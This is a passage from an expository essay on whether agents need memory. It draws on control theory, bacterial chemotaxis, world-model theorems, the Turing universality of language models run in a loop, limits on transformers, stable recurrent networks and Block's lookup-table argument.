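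In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove a related result about agents that must work in several versions of an environment without being told which one they are in. Suppose that performing well in either of two versions means passing through the same state, and that no action is good there in both versions. Then if an agent does well enough in both, its memory on reaching that state must differ between the versions, at least in probability. The condition on actions is needed because an agent with one action that works well in both versions doesn't have to tell them apart.

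The test environment, ForkWorld, is a corridor that ends in a fork, with one goal up and another down. The agent can see its position and which goal it should reach. In half the runs the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, and the corridor gives no sign of this because the horizontal controls always work normally. An agent that commits to one control at the fork succeeds half the time. An agent with memory can press a control, see which way it moves, and turn back if it went the wrong way.

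Yamin and colleagues trained each type of agent eight times from different random starting points. The memoryless agent succeeded in 19% of test runs, two agents with recurrent networks in 75% and 78%, and an agent given the last three steps as input in 88%. A memoryless agent that was told which version it was in succeeded every time.

The gap between 50% and 100% comes from missing information, while the memoryless agent's fall from 50% to 19% is a failure of training. Yamin and colleagues explain that the same observation called for opposite actions in different runs, so the network never settled on either and often dithered at the fork. Training also held back the recurrent agents, since even one told the version reached only 78%.

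The researchers also tried to identify the version from each agent's internal activity. On the first arrival at the fork, they did no better than chance with any agent, because none had yet pressed a vertical control. On later visits, they identified the version 97% to 100% of the time from agents with memory, and exactly half the time from the memoryless one.

Yamin and colleagues prove that information about the hidden version has to reach the policy. They conclude that the agent must encode it internally, but their proof leaves open where the information is kept. They define memory as any function of the history that the policy reads, so a written transcript would qualify just as a recurrent network does. Among the agents that were not told the version, the best result came from a window of three steps, which isn't recurrent state either.

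### Cancelling a steady disturbance

Control theory reached a similar result earlier, for machines that hold a quantity at a target. Let *x* be the distance from the target, *u* the controller's correction and *d* a steady disturbance from outside, with

d*x*/d*t* = −*x* + *u* + *d*

The term −*x* means that the error would fade if nothing else acted on the system. With the memoryless rule *u* = −9*x* and a disturbance of *d* = 1, the equation becomes d*x*/d*t* = −10*x* + 1, and the system comes to rest at *x* = 0.1. A stronger rule, *u* = −99*x*, reduces the error to 0.01. No rule of this form eliminates the error, because the correction is proportional to the error and would be zero if the error were zero.

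An *integrator*, the continuous version of a PID controller's running sum, adds a variable *z* with d*z*/d*t* = *x*. The correction is now *u* = −9*x* − 9*z*. Since *z* changes whenever *x* isn't 0, the system can come to rest only when *x* = 0. At rest, *z* is 1/9, which makes the correction exactly −1. If the disturbance doubles, *z* settles at 2/9. The integrator is a state whose final value records the size of the disturbance.

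This is another form of the problem of the two places. When *x* is 0, the right correction is −1 if the disturbance *d* is 1 and −2 if it is 2, but the observation is the same in both cases. A rule that depends only on *x* gives one correction for *x* = 0, so it can be right for only one size of disturbance. If the designer knows in advance that *d* is 1, the memoryless rule *u* = −9*x* − 1 works perfectly, just as the cart could deal with a wind whose strength its designer knew.

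Francis and Wonham generalised this in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (1976). They proved that a controller for a linear system must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbance if it is to remove the error completely and keep doing so when the system's properties change slightly. The copy is an integrator for a constant disturbance, which obeys d*d*/d*t* = 0, and an oscillator of the same frequency for a sinusoidal one.

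The principle applies only to perfect regulation by linear controllers. If an error of 0.1 is acceptable, the memoryless rule is good enough. In the idealised equation above, a memoryless nonlinear switch that applies −2 whenever *x* is positive and +2 whenever *x* is negative will bring *x* to 0 for any steady disturbance smaller than 2, and will hold it there by flipping back and forth infinitely fast. A real switch takes time to flip, so *x* would keep wobbling around the target.

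### Bacteria and odour plumes

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* searches for food by swimming in fairly straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that point it in a new, random direction. Its body is only about two thousandths of a millimetre long, too short to reliably compare the concentration of food at its two ends. The cell therefore can't detect from a single reading whether it is swimming towards the food or away from it.

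Segall, Block and Berg (1986), in *Temporal Comparisons in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, measured how the cell deals with this. They tethered cells to glass by a flagellum, one of the filaments that propel them, so that the motor turned the whole body. The direction of rotation showed whether the cell would have been running or tumbling if free. They then exposed the cells to pulses, steps and gradual changes of attractant. The responses fitted a comparison over the past four seconds. The cell weights the last second positively and the three seconds before it negatively, and responds to the difference.

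In a simplified version with equal weights within each period, if the concentration rises by 1 unit per second, the average over the last second is 2 units higher than the average over the three seconds before. If the concentration is constant, the difference is 0, whether the level is 5 units or 500. The cell therefore responds to the direction of change and ignores the background level.

Segall and colleagues also tested mutants that lacked the enzymes that add methyl groups to the cell's receptors and remove them. These mutants weighted the last second much as normal cells do, but they did not compare it with the earlier period and failed to adapt to small steps within 12 seconds. The pattern of methyl groups is a recurrent state in a single cell.

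Bacteria can't gather around food if they swim at a constant speed and their tumbling rate depends only on the present concentration. If many cells are spread evenly through the water and swim in all directions at the same speed, equal numbers enter and leave every small region. A tumble only changes a cell's direction, and the directions are already random, so the cells stay evenly spread however often they tumble in each place. But a cell that swam more slowly where food was plentiful would spend more time there, without needing memory. Whether this goal requires memory therefore depends partly on what the body can vary.

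Following a smell through turbulent air is harder because the wind breaks the odour into separate patches, so a searcher may smell nothing for some time while still on course. In *Olfactory Search with Finite-State Controllers*, Verano, Panizon and Celani (2023) optimised controllers with a small number of discrete memory states for this task in simulation. The controllers moved in extended patterns that resemble those of living searchers. Verano and colleagues interpreted the memory states as approximate clocks and rough spatial maps. This suggests that a searcher can search effectively without a full probability map of where the source might be.

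Rando, James and colleagues (2025), in *Q-Learning with Temporal Memory to Navigate Turbulence*, gave simulated searchers even less information. The agents had no spatial perception and responded only to odour. Their memory summarised the recent odour trace as one of a few states, based on two of its features. A searcher whose memory is too short treats every gap between odour patches as a sign that it has lost the trail, while one whose memory is too long keeps going after it has left the plume. With the best memory length, agents ignored gaps inside the plume and started a recovery strategy outside it. When the agents learned that strategy themselves, they mostly moved from side to side across the wind, as flying insects do.

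Both odour studies are simulations, so they show what a small memory can achieve, not what any animal stores. The bacterial experiment is more direct evidence that an organism uses memory, because the bacteria no longer made the comparison once the enzymes were removed.

### Does a world model have to change from step to step?

An agent that can predict the effects of its actions has a *world model*. According to Conant and Ashby's 1970 *good regulator theorem*, every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. If having such a model always meant updating an internal picture of the world, every sufficiently capable agent would need memory.

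In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object that the good regulator theorem proves less than its slogan suggests. The theorem shows that, under strong assumptions, the regulator must follow a deterministic policy, and even a policy that takes the same action in every state would count as a model. They aim to prove a more substantial result about world models, by which they mean estimates of the transition probabilities *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*).

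Their theorem assumes a fully observed environment with finitely many states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the transition probabilities never change. The agent is a deterministic rule that takes a history and a goal and gives an action. Goals can be sequences of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The *depth n* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent's failure rate δ means that its chance of achieving any goal up to depth *n* is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For any such agent with *n* greater than 1, an observer can work out each transition probability *P* from the policy alone, with an error of at most

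√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For *P* = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 when *n* = 100 and at most about 0.007 when *n* = 10,000.

The proof relies on the agent's choices between goals. Suppose action *a* in state *s* leads to *s′* with probability 0.3, and the agent will try it ten times. The agent can choose the goal that the action leads to *s′* at most *r* times or the goal that it does so more than *r* times. The chance of at most two successes is 38%, so for *r* = 2 an optimal agent chooses "more than two". The chance of at most three is 65%, so for *r* = 3 it chooses "at most three". An observer who sees the choice switch at three knows that the probability is between 0.2 and 0.4. With a thousand tries, the switching point would determine the probability to within about 0.001.

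Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The theorem doesn't require the world model to change while the agent acts. The transition probabilities are constant, so a correct estimate of them can be constant too. The observer also only needs to know the agent's first action for each goal, and a table written before the run could list all of these actions. A stateless function can therefore contain a world model as Richens and colleagues define it. They describe the model as encoded in the agent's policy and don't claim that the agent uses it to plan.

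Pursuing the goals can still require memory, for a different reason. Richens and colleagues note that sequential goals are generally not Markovian, so they let their agents use the history. In one of their examples, a robot has to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger. If it can't see from the hall which rooms are clean, it has to remember which ones it has cleaned.

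The goals in the proof need little of this memory. In Cifuentes's account, the agent's first action commits it to one of the two goals. After that it can follow a fixed routine of going to state *s*, taking action *a* and returning to *s*. It doesn't have to count the tries, because it can't control the outcomes and extra tries do no harm. It only has to distinguish its first step from later ones, which takes one bit. The memory it needs during the run stays at one bit even as the number of tries grows from ten to ten thousand and the policy has to contain an increasingly accurate model.

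A world model isn't always necessary either. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent need not have one if it is optimal only for goals it must achieve on its next step, since its policy may contain no information about the transition probabilities.

Their theorem covers only fully observed environments. Cifuentes extends it to partial observation and to agents that act at random, provided that the failure rate is below one half. The extension applies even if every state looks the same, because the goals refer to the hidden states and the agent can achieve a goal without noticing. In the proof, the agent chooses its first action carefully and then moves at random, which is optimal only because taking a long time carries no penalty. Cifuentes adds that if the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world. Both the original theorem and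 the extension are about knowledge that can stay fixed.

The situation is different when the environment's dynamics vary from one run to the next. In a second theorem, Yamin and colleagues prove that if an agent's memory contains enough information to estimate how well each action would serve a range of test goals, an observer could use that memory to approximate the local transition probabilities of the version of the environment the agent is in. In ForkWorld, they trained a separate network to predict the agent's next position at the fork from its internal activity and chosen action. For one of the recurrent agents, the network was wrong 17% of the time, compared with 46% for a guess that ignored the agent's activity. For the memoryless agent, the network did no better than the guess.

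A fixed policy could contain complete models of both versions of ForkWorld. Earlier training cannot supply the single bit that specifies which version applies, because the controls are reset for each run and the agent can discover them only by pressing one and seeing which way it moves.

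## Why can any computation be written as a stateless function in a loop?

In ForkWorld, an agent has to use what it learned from its first press of a control when making later decisions. A stateless function can do this if the loop passes the information back to it, and the same arrangement works for anything a computer can compute. At each step, the function receives a complete description of the computation's current state and returns a description of the next state.

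### From a machine to a step function

The standard mathematical model of a computer is the *Turing machine*, which Alan Turing introduced in 1936. It has a tape divided into cells that each hold one symbol, a head at one of the cells, and a control that is in one of a finite number of states. For each combination of control state and symbol under the head, a fixed table specifies either that the machine halts or which symbol it writes, which state the control enters and which direction the head moves. According to the *Church–Turing thesis*, which computer scientists generally accept, a Turing machine can carry out any mechanical procedure.

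The table never changes, so only the control state, the tape's contents and the head's position vary during a run. Together they make up the machine's *configuration*. The tape has no fixed end, but after any finite number of steps the machine has visited only finitely many cells, so we can write the configuration down in full. The *step function* takes a configuration, looks up the matching entry in the table and returns the next configuration.

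For example, a machine can add 1 to a binary number. It starts at the rightmost digit in a control state called "carry". If the head is over a 1, the machine writes 0, moves left and stays in "carry". If the head is over a 0 or a blank cell, it writes 1 and halts. Starting from 1011 (eleven), the loop calls the step function three times and ends with 1100 (twelve).

| | Control state | Tape | Head position |
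|---|---|---|---|
| Start | carry | 1011 | 4 |
| After call 1 | carry | 1010 | 3 |
| After call 2 | carry | 1000 | 2 |
| After call 3 | halt | 1100 | 2 |

Each row depends only on the row above it, so somebody could copy the third row onto paper, switch the computer off and finish the addition on a different computer a year later. The loop reproduces the machine's run exactly, however long it is, because the first configuration is correct and each call turns a correct configuration into the correct next one.

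Many processes receive new inputs while they run. In that case the step function takes the current state *s* and the latest input *x*, and returns the next state *s′* and an output *y*:

step(*s*, *x*) = (*s′*, *y*)

Poole and Mackworth's controller has this form, since their remember function gives *s′* and their do function gives *y*. If the process involves chance, the loop can generate random numbers and pass them in as a third input, *r*. The function then always returns the same result for the same *s*, *x* and *r*. Many programs instead use a pseudo-random generator, which calculates each number from a stored one. That stored number becomes part of *s*.

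### A parity tracker in three forms

A parity tracker receives one bit at a time and reports whether the number of 1s so far is odd (1) or even (0). For the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1 it should output 1, 0, 0, 1. A programmer could write it in three ways:

- A *stateful object* stores one bit, which starts at 0. It flips the bit whenever it receives a 1, and then reports it.
- A *step function* receives the old bit and the new input. It returns the new bit twice, once as the next state and once as the output.
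- A *history function* receives all the inputs so far, counts the 1s and reports whether the count is odd.

| Input | Bit stored in the object afterwards | Step function | History function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | step(0, 1) = (1, 1) | f(1) = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | step(1, 1) = (0, 0) | f(1, 1) = 0 |
| 0 | 0 | step(0, 0) = (0, 0) | f(1, 1, 0) = 0 |
| 1 | 1 | step(0, 1) = (1, 1) | f(1, 1, 0, 1) = 1 |

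The three programs give identical outputs. The first and last calls to the step function are also identical to each other. Nothing in either call indicates whether it comes at the start or end of the run, and the function doesn't require that information.

The three forms differ in what the loop carries and how much work each call takes. The loop carries one bit with the step function, but with the history function it carries a list that grows with each input, and the function reads the whole list on every call. For 1,000 inputs, the step function reads 1,000 input bits in total, while the history function reads 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500.

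We can always convert a step function into a history function by starting from the initial state and applying the step function to each input in turn. If the process is random, the history function needs more than the inputs. Suppose the delivery robot tosses a coin each morning to decide which end of the corridor to search first. Its camera images don't reveal the result, so the history function also needs either the result or a record of the robot's actions.

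### Kleene's theorem and the single loop

Mathematicians knew that one loop was enough before anybody had built an electronic computer. Stephen Kleene's *normal form theorem*, from 1936, shows that every computable function *f* can be written as

*f*(*x*) = *U*( μ*y* *T*(*e*, *x*, *y*) )

Here *e* is a number that encodes the program for *f*, and *y* is a number that might encode a record of every configuration in a run. *T* checks whether *y* encodes the record of program *e* running on input *x* and halting. The symbol μ means "the smallest *y* that passes", so the formula describes a loop that tries 0, 1, 2 and so on until *T* accepts one. *U* then extracts the answer from the record. *T* and *U* are the same for every function. Both are *primitive recursive*, which means a program can compute them using only loops whose number of repetitions is known before they start, so the search for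 *y* is the only open-ended loop.

Kleene's loop is too slow to be practical because it searches for a record of the whole computation by checking one candidate after another. Adding 1 to eleven takes three steps and so has four configurations. If each configuration took ten bits to encode, the record would be a 40-bit number, and the search could go through about a trillion candidates to find it.

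Programmers know a more practical version, a form of the *structured program theorem*. We can draw any program as a flowchart and number its boxes. A variable *p*, called a *program counter*, holds the number of the next box. The program then needs only one loop, which reads *p*, runs the box with that number and sets *p* to the number of the box that follows. The loop stops when *p* is 0. The jumps and inner loops of the original program become changes to *p*.

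David Harel reviewed the literature in 1980 and called the single-loop version of this result a folk theorem. He traced it to Kleene's theorem and to the 1946 description of the von Neumann architecture, the design behind most modern computers. A processor of that kind runs every program as one loop, in the sense that it repeatedly fetches the instruction at the address in its program counter, carries it out and updates the counter. Writers often credit the result to a 1966 paper by Corrado Böhm and Giuseppe Jacopini, which Harel said was "apparently more often cited than read in detail". He argued that people usually misdescribed what the paper had proved. Its construction converts a flowchart piece by piece and can produce many loops.

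Donald Knuth objected that the conversion completely loses the structure of the original program. If a program has a loop over pages and an inner loop over lines, a reader can see how the work is organised. The conversion turns the same instructions into a flat list of numbered cases. The program still gives the right results, but a reader has to reconstruct the organisation by following the values of *p*.

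The added variable matters because a program's place in the flowchart is information about what has happened so far. In 1973, S. Rao Kosaraju proved that if a program has a loop with two distinct exits, standard sequences, choices and loops can't reproduce it from the same basic actions and tests unless the programmer adds a variable. That is a separate question from whether a system that carries such a variable around a loop has lost its memory or only moved it.

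### A language model as the step function

Given the text so far, a language model returns a probability for each possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. A loop picks one token, adds it to the text and calls the model again. This process is called *autoregressive decoding*. If the loop always picks the most probable token (*greedy* decoding), every step is deterministic and the text serves as the configuration.

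But a model has a limited *context window*, the longest stretch of text it can receive in one call. If the loop always supplies the latest *N* tokens, anything older is lost, and the system can't work on an input longer than the window.

*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) got around this by changing which part of the text the model receives. The loop gives the model the symbols at the front of the text, adds the model's output to the back, and moves the window forward by one symbol. Text that has left the window returns later as the model's own output, so the text works as a circular queue.

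The result is a *Lag system*, a model of computation that Hao Wang described in 1963. A Lag system has a finite list of rules, each of which gives an output for a particular sequence of *N* symbols. At each step, the system finds the rule that matches the first *N* symbols of its string, adds that rule's output to the end and deletes the first symbol.

To simulate a Turing machine, a Lag system has to keep track of the head. Suppose the rules look at two symbols at a time and the string is a b C d, where the capital marks the head's position. Each rule adds a copy of the first symbol to the end of the string, as a capital if the second symbol is a capital and in lower case otherwise.

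| String | First two symbols | Symbol added |
|---|---|---|
| a b C d | a b | a |
| b C d a | b C | B |
| C d a B | C d | c |
| d a B c | d a | d |
| a B c d | | |

After four steps the string is back in its original order and the head has moved one place to the left. Moving the head to the right is much harder, because each new symbol depends on the old symbol and its right-hand neighbour, so information can pass only to the left. Schuurmans and colleagues solved this by sending two markers, one fast and one slow, leftwards all the way round the string. In their full simulation, a move to the left takes 2*n* steps for a string of *n* symbols, and a move to the right takes *n*(*n* − 1)² + 3*n*. With 100 symbols, a move to the left takes 200 calls to the model and a move to the right takes 980,400.

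They applied the method to a universal Turing machine, which can simulate any other Turing machine when given a description of it. This one has only 15 control states and two tape symbols. The corresponding Lag system has 2,027 rules and 262 symbols, each of which combines a tape symbol with any control state and marker at that position. They put all the rules in a prompt for gemini-1.5-pro-001, a Google language model released in 2024. They gave the model this prompt followed by each pair of symbols that has a rule, one pair at a time, using greedy decoding and fixed random seeds. The model returned the correct output in all 2,027 cases.

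Those cases cover runs of any length, because the model receives only the prompt and two symbols at each step and keeps nothing from earlier calls. A system with hidden state would be harder to test, because its response to the same two symbols could change during the run. The conclusion holds only if the model always responds to the same input in exactly the same way.

The model itself, however, contributes only a reliable lookup. The prompt lists the rules, so on each call the model finds the matching entry and copies out the answer. The universality comes from the rules and the loop. Schuurmans and colleagues acknowledge that their decoding method might seem peculiar, because a language model is trained to predict the token immediately after its context, while their loop puts that token at the end of a string that may be much longer than the context.

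### Why some steps must add two symbols

Of the 2,027 rules, 2,011 add one symbol and 16 add two. Every step deletes one symbol, so if every rule added only one, the string would stay the same length. The system could then simulate only a *linear bounded automaton*, a Turing machine whose head never leaves the part of the tape that held its input. The 16 rules apply when the head reaches the marker at the end of the string. They replace the marker with a blank cell followed by a new marker, so the tape grows by one cell.

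Room to grow matters because a system with fixed storage has only finitely many configurations. With 100 cells, the machine with 15 control states and two symbols has at most 15 × 100 × 2^100 configurations, about 1.9 × 10^33. If it runs for more steps than that without halting, it must have repeated a configuration. It will then loop forever, because each configuration determines the next. We could therefore decide, in principle, whether any linear bounded automaton will halt on a given input. Turing proved that no procedure can decide this for every Turing machine, so a system whose string never grows can't simulate them all.

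Every physical computer has finite storage, and so does every language model running on one. Calling such a system universal means that its step function could carry out any computation if the loop could always supply more storage. Without new input, the real system would eventually halt or repeat itself, however large its storage.

### Later results and criticism

Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, reduced the system to 1,857 rules and 249 symbols. Fourteen of the rules add two symbols. An automated search found a prompt with which Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct followed every rule. Because this model's weights are public, anyone with a copy can check the result, which is harder with a model that runs only on a company's servers.

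They also tested untrained networks with random weights. Such a network can't follow a written prompt, so they trained two smaller networks, one to translate the Lag system's symbols into inputs for the random network and one to translate its outputs back. The random network itself stayed fixed. When it was above a minimum size, which varied with the type of network, they found translations that made it follow all 1,857 rules. They conclude that a language model can already compute anything computable before it is trained, and that training makes this ability easier for people to use.

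The translation treats each symbol separately, so the random network has to combine the two symbols in each pair. But training selected the translation so that these combinations would be correct. The experiment shows that a random network's behaviour is varied enough for a suitable translation to use, but not that the network does anything useful without that translation.

Lewandowski and colleagues also argue that when a language model fails at a computable task, the failure can in principle be attributed to the prompt, since some prompt would produce the right behaviour. This is true of their system, with its unusual loop and unlimited string, but it is little help in judging an ordinary chatbot, because that prompt may be impossible to find or may require an enormous number of calls.

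Cui, Wei and He (2026) make a more basic criticism in *Position*. They examined the many papers that call transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, "Turing-complete", meaning able to compute anything a Turing machine can. They found that most of the proofs let the context window or the precision of the network's numbers grow with the length of the input or of the run, which amounts to using a different network for each length. Electronic circuits show why that is a weaker result. For any task that a computer can complete in a limited time, engineers could design one circuit for 10-bit inputs, another for 11-bit inputs and so on, but no single circuit in that series would be a universal computer.

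Cui and colleagues instead keep the model fixed and ask what the whole system can compute under different methods of managing the context.

| How the loop manages text that exceeds the window | What the system can compute |
|---|---|
| Replaces earlier text with a summary of limited length | no more than a machine with a fixed amount of storage |
| Takes symbols from the front and adds one at the back | exactly as much as a Turing machine with storage proportional to its input |
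| Takes symbols from the front and can add two at the back | anything a Turing machine can |
| Lets the model read and write an unlimited external memory | anything a Turing machine can |

Many coding assistants use summaries of this kind. Such a system can't check whether two long strings are the same if it reads them in order and has to summarise the first before it reaches the second. Suppose a summary has ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, which allows 10^50 different summaries. There are more than 10^60 strings of 200 bits, so at least two of them must have the same summary. If the second string matches one of these two, the right answer depends on which of them the system read first, but the system gives the same answer either way. An agent has the same problem when it confuses two histories that call for different actions.

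Cui and colleagues also point out that if the loop can run ordinary computer programs when the model requests it, the whole system is universal regardless of the model. Many current agents can run programs this way. Universality is therefore very weak evidence of how capable the model inside such an agent is.

### What a single call can't do

The step function of a Turing machine does a small, fixed amount of work in each call, and the loop provides as many calls as the task requires. A language model can do far more in one call, but still a limited amount. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so the number of sequential stages is fixed, although each stage can do a great deal in parallel.

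In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that circuits with a fixed number of layers can simulate any such transformer if the precision of the transformer's numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. The circuits consist of threshold gates, which output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1. They can compute parity because they can count all the 1s at once. But suppose somebody shuffles five cups a thousand times, and we want to work out their final order from a written list of the shuffles. Most theorists believe that these circuits can't solve this problem for lists of every length, though nobody has proved it. A step function makes the problem easy, because each call only has to apply one shuffle to the current order, which is one of 120 possibilities.

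Another limit on single calls doesn't depend on an unproven belief. The number of operations in one call to a standard transformer grows roughly with the square of the input's length, *n*. Theorists have proved that some problems can be solved in about *n*⁴ operations but not in about *n*², so no single call can solve them at every length. In a later paper, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that transformers can solve every problem that takes polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, if they can first generate enough intermediate text. Generating that text means calling the model in a loop. This result also assumes precision that grows with length, so Cui and colleagues' criticism applies to it.

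In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved that a single transformer with fixed weights and precision can't even do arithmetic correctly on all inputs when they can be of any length, whether or not it writes intermediate text. One reason is that rounding eventually makes the signals marking each token's position repeat.

Unlimited precision doesn't fully solve the problem. In the transformers they study, changing one token other than the last changes the network's final output by at most

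*C* × (ln *n*)^(*L* − 1) / *n*

where *n* is the length of the input, *L* is the number of layers and *C* is a constant for that network. For two layers, increasing the length from a thousand tokens to a million makes this limit 500 times smaller. On a long enough input, changing one token therefore has almost no effect.

This is a serious problem for the history function in the parity example, because flipping any one bit reverses the correct answer. If the network must score each token it generates above the alternatives by some fixed margin, then beyond a certain length it will give the same answer for two inputs that differ in one bit. Writing out intermediate steps in the same context doesn't help, because the first token of the working will be the same for both inputs, and so will every token after it. The step function avoids the problem because each call receives only two bits. The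 two functions are mathematically equivalent, but a fixed transformer can reliably compute only the step function for a sequence of any length.

This also explains why Schuurmans and colleagues got a positive result and Qiao and colleagues a negative one. The Gemini model never receives more than a fixed prompt and two symbols, while the transformer in Qiao and colleagues' proof receives the whole, growing sequence. Qiao and colleagues also prove that for every Turing machine, some agent that combines fixed-precision transformers with a memory and simple tools can reproduce the machine's results on inputs of any length.

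### When recent inputs can replace the state

Writing a process as a step function is always possible, but the loop has to pass the state back each time. In some cases a function can manage with only the last few inputs. Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, worked out when this is possible for *recurrent neural networks*, which update an internal state *h* with each new input *x*:

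*h_t* = φ(*h*_(*t* − 1), *x_t*)

They call a network *stable* if there is a number λ below 1 such that, whenever two copies of the network in different states receive the same input, the distance between their states shrinks to at most λ times what it was. Each further input shrinks it again, so the effect of anything that happened long ago fades away. A *feedforward* network, which in their definition uses only a fixed number of recent inputs, can then give nearly the same results. To keep its state within ε of the original, it needs the last *k* inputs, where

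*k* ≥ log(*B* / ((1 − λ)ε)) / log(1/λ)

and *B* depends on how large the inputs are and how strongly they affect the state. For *B* = 1 and ε = 0.01, the network needs the last 8 inputs if λ = 0.5, the last 66 if λ = 0.9 and the last 917 if λ = 0.99.

The running average in the toilet-paper example is stable, with λ = 0.95, because the old average keeps 95% of its weight each day. The parity tracker is not stable. If two copies start with different bits, they will still differ after any sequence of shared inputs, because each input either flips both bits or leaves both alone. A bit from a million steps ago still affects the answer, so no window of recent inputs is long enough, and something has to carry the parity forward.

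Miller and Hardt also tested how much stability hurts performance. They trained two types of recurrent network on four tasks, then retrained them while forcing them to be stable. The simpler type did about equally well either way. The stable version of the other type, the *long short-term memory* network or LSTM, did about as well as the original at predicting notes in Bach chorales and labelling the words in airline queries, but worse at predicting text. On a word-prediction test, its perplexity, a measure of error where lower is better, was 113.2, compared with 95.7 for the original.

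They argue that the unstable LSTMs behave stably on the data they actually receive, but a rise of 18% is large enough to suggest that forcing stability worsens performance on some tasks. They conclude that when the two versions do equally well, either the task doesn't require long-term memory or the unstable network doesn't have it.

*When recurrent models don't need to be recurrent* (Miller, 2018) collects evidence from other researchers that supports the same conclusion. One feedforward language model that used only the last 25 words did better than a large LSTM on a test designed to reward the use of distant context. Another LSTM limited to 13 words of context did as well as one with no limit. Miller conjectures that recurrent networks trained in practice are effectively feedforward, perhaps because the usual training method can't train a network to use information from long ago. These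 experiments measured average success at predicting the next item in a sequence, where the distant past often matters little. An agent that put down a parcel a thousand steps ago may need a particular fact from that moment, which a window of recent inputs no longer contains.

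## Does the loop remove the memory or only move it?

A stateless function in a loop can reproduce any computable process, including any agent that a computer could run. Rewriting an agent this way moves its state from the function to the loop, which has to pass it back at the next call. The function's lack of memory therefore doesn't show that agency needs none.

The parity tracker stops working if the loop no longer passes back the bit that the function last returned. Suppose the loop passes in 0 every time instead. For the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, the function then outputs 1, 1, 0, 1, but the correct answers are 1, 0, 0, 1. Over a long random sequence, the outputs are right half the time, no better than guessing, even though the function hasn't changed.

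The task determines the minimum information the loop must carry from one step to the next. If a robot has to keep track of which of ten rooms it has searched, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible combinations of searched and unsearched rooms. If each combination calls for different behaviour later, the loop must carry at least ten bits. A programmer can store them in a register, a transcript or strips of tape on the doors, but the minimum is the same in each case.

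### The hidden channel in a chat program

A chatbot's user types a message and gets a reply, so the program looks like a function from one piece of text to another. Waites (2026), in *The Agent That Doesn’t Know Itself*, describes what happens behind the screen. The software that calls the model keeps the conversation and sends all of it with each new message, so the full function is

(message, history) → (reply, longer history)

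The longer history goes back in as input with the next message, but the user sees only the message and the reply. Waites describes this using a *trace*, a mathematical operation from category theory that connects one of a process's outputs to one of its inputs and hides the connection from outside.

The model alone is stateless, but the model and its loop together have a state that grows at every turn. Each reply depends on the earlier conversation as well as the latest message, so "yes, do that" gets different replies at different points. Waites writes that the model has a limited amount of memory, meaning its context window, but the loop has to put the earlier messages in that window at every call.

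Whether the agent has memory therefore depends on whether "the agent" means the function or the function with its loop. If an agent is whatever reliably brings about an outcome, which one qualifies depends partly on the task. In ForkWorld, a function that receives only the current observation can't reliably reach the goal, but the same kind of function can if the loop also supplies the last few steps. For a task like the thermostat's, the function needs nothing from earlier steps.

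Computers contain many stateless parts, such as the circuit that adds two numbers in a processor. Its output depends only on its present inputs, but the computer still needs memory to keep a company's accounts. This distinction is harder to see with a chat model because the model handles much more of the task than an adder does. The model can receive the whole history only because the software has stored it, so the transcript is the belief state of the larger system. This holds even though the model seems to be an exception to the rule in *The Agent Function* that no agent has direct access to its whole history.

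### Block's lookup table

The most extreme version of a stateless agent is a table that lists an action for every possible history. With ten possible observations at each step, the table needs ten entries for step 1, a hundred for step 2 and 10^20 for step 20 alone. If the agent's choices are deterministic, the table can omit its past actions, because they follow from the observations.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagined such a table for the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and must tell which is which. Programmers list every hour-long conversation in which one side's contributions are sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. After the judge's second sentence, it searches for conversations that begin with all three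 sentences so far, and so on. In another version, the programmers write a branching tree with one sensible reply to each thing the judge could say at each point.

Both machines have memory. The first has to store the conversation so far to search for it, and the second has to store its current position in the tree. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, estimates that a tree for about 50 exchanges would have some 10^17,500 nodes, even if the judge has to use mostly common words. A tree that size would not fit in the observable universe, but a number identifying one node would take only about 58,000 bits, or 7 kilobytes. Without that number, the machine would fail as soon as the judge asked "Why did you say that?"

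A small writable memory can also replace a large part of a lookup table. McDermott considers a judge who says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks the program to repeat the name. A pure table needs a separate branch for every possible name, even though the branches can be otherwise identical. A program that stores the name needs only one branch. For the same reason, a parity table indexed by history needs about a million entries for step 20, while the step function needs four rules for the whole run.

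Block was arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever somebody says. His machine has that capacity, but he thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every reply in advance. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. But if engineers built general methods of learning and problem solving into a machine, he would credit the resulting intelligence to the machine.

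He also answers the objection that the table is impossibly large. He is attacking a claim about what intelligence means, so he needs only a logically possible counterexample. He answers the complaint that any such table covers a limited time by pointing out that people die too, so nobody could pass a test that lasted 500 years.

McDermott objects that Block compares a person with the trivial program that searches the table, when he should compare the person with the whole table. He also argues that the table needn't come from a team of writers. Suppose scientists had a working computational model of a person. The model could pass through only finitely many states in an hour, so another program could work out the model's reply to every possible sequence of inputs and store the results as a tree. McDermott concludes that if we attribute mental states to the original model, we should also attribute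 them to this "optimized" version, so we can't dismiss the table's intelligence out of hand.

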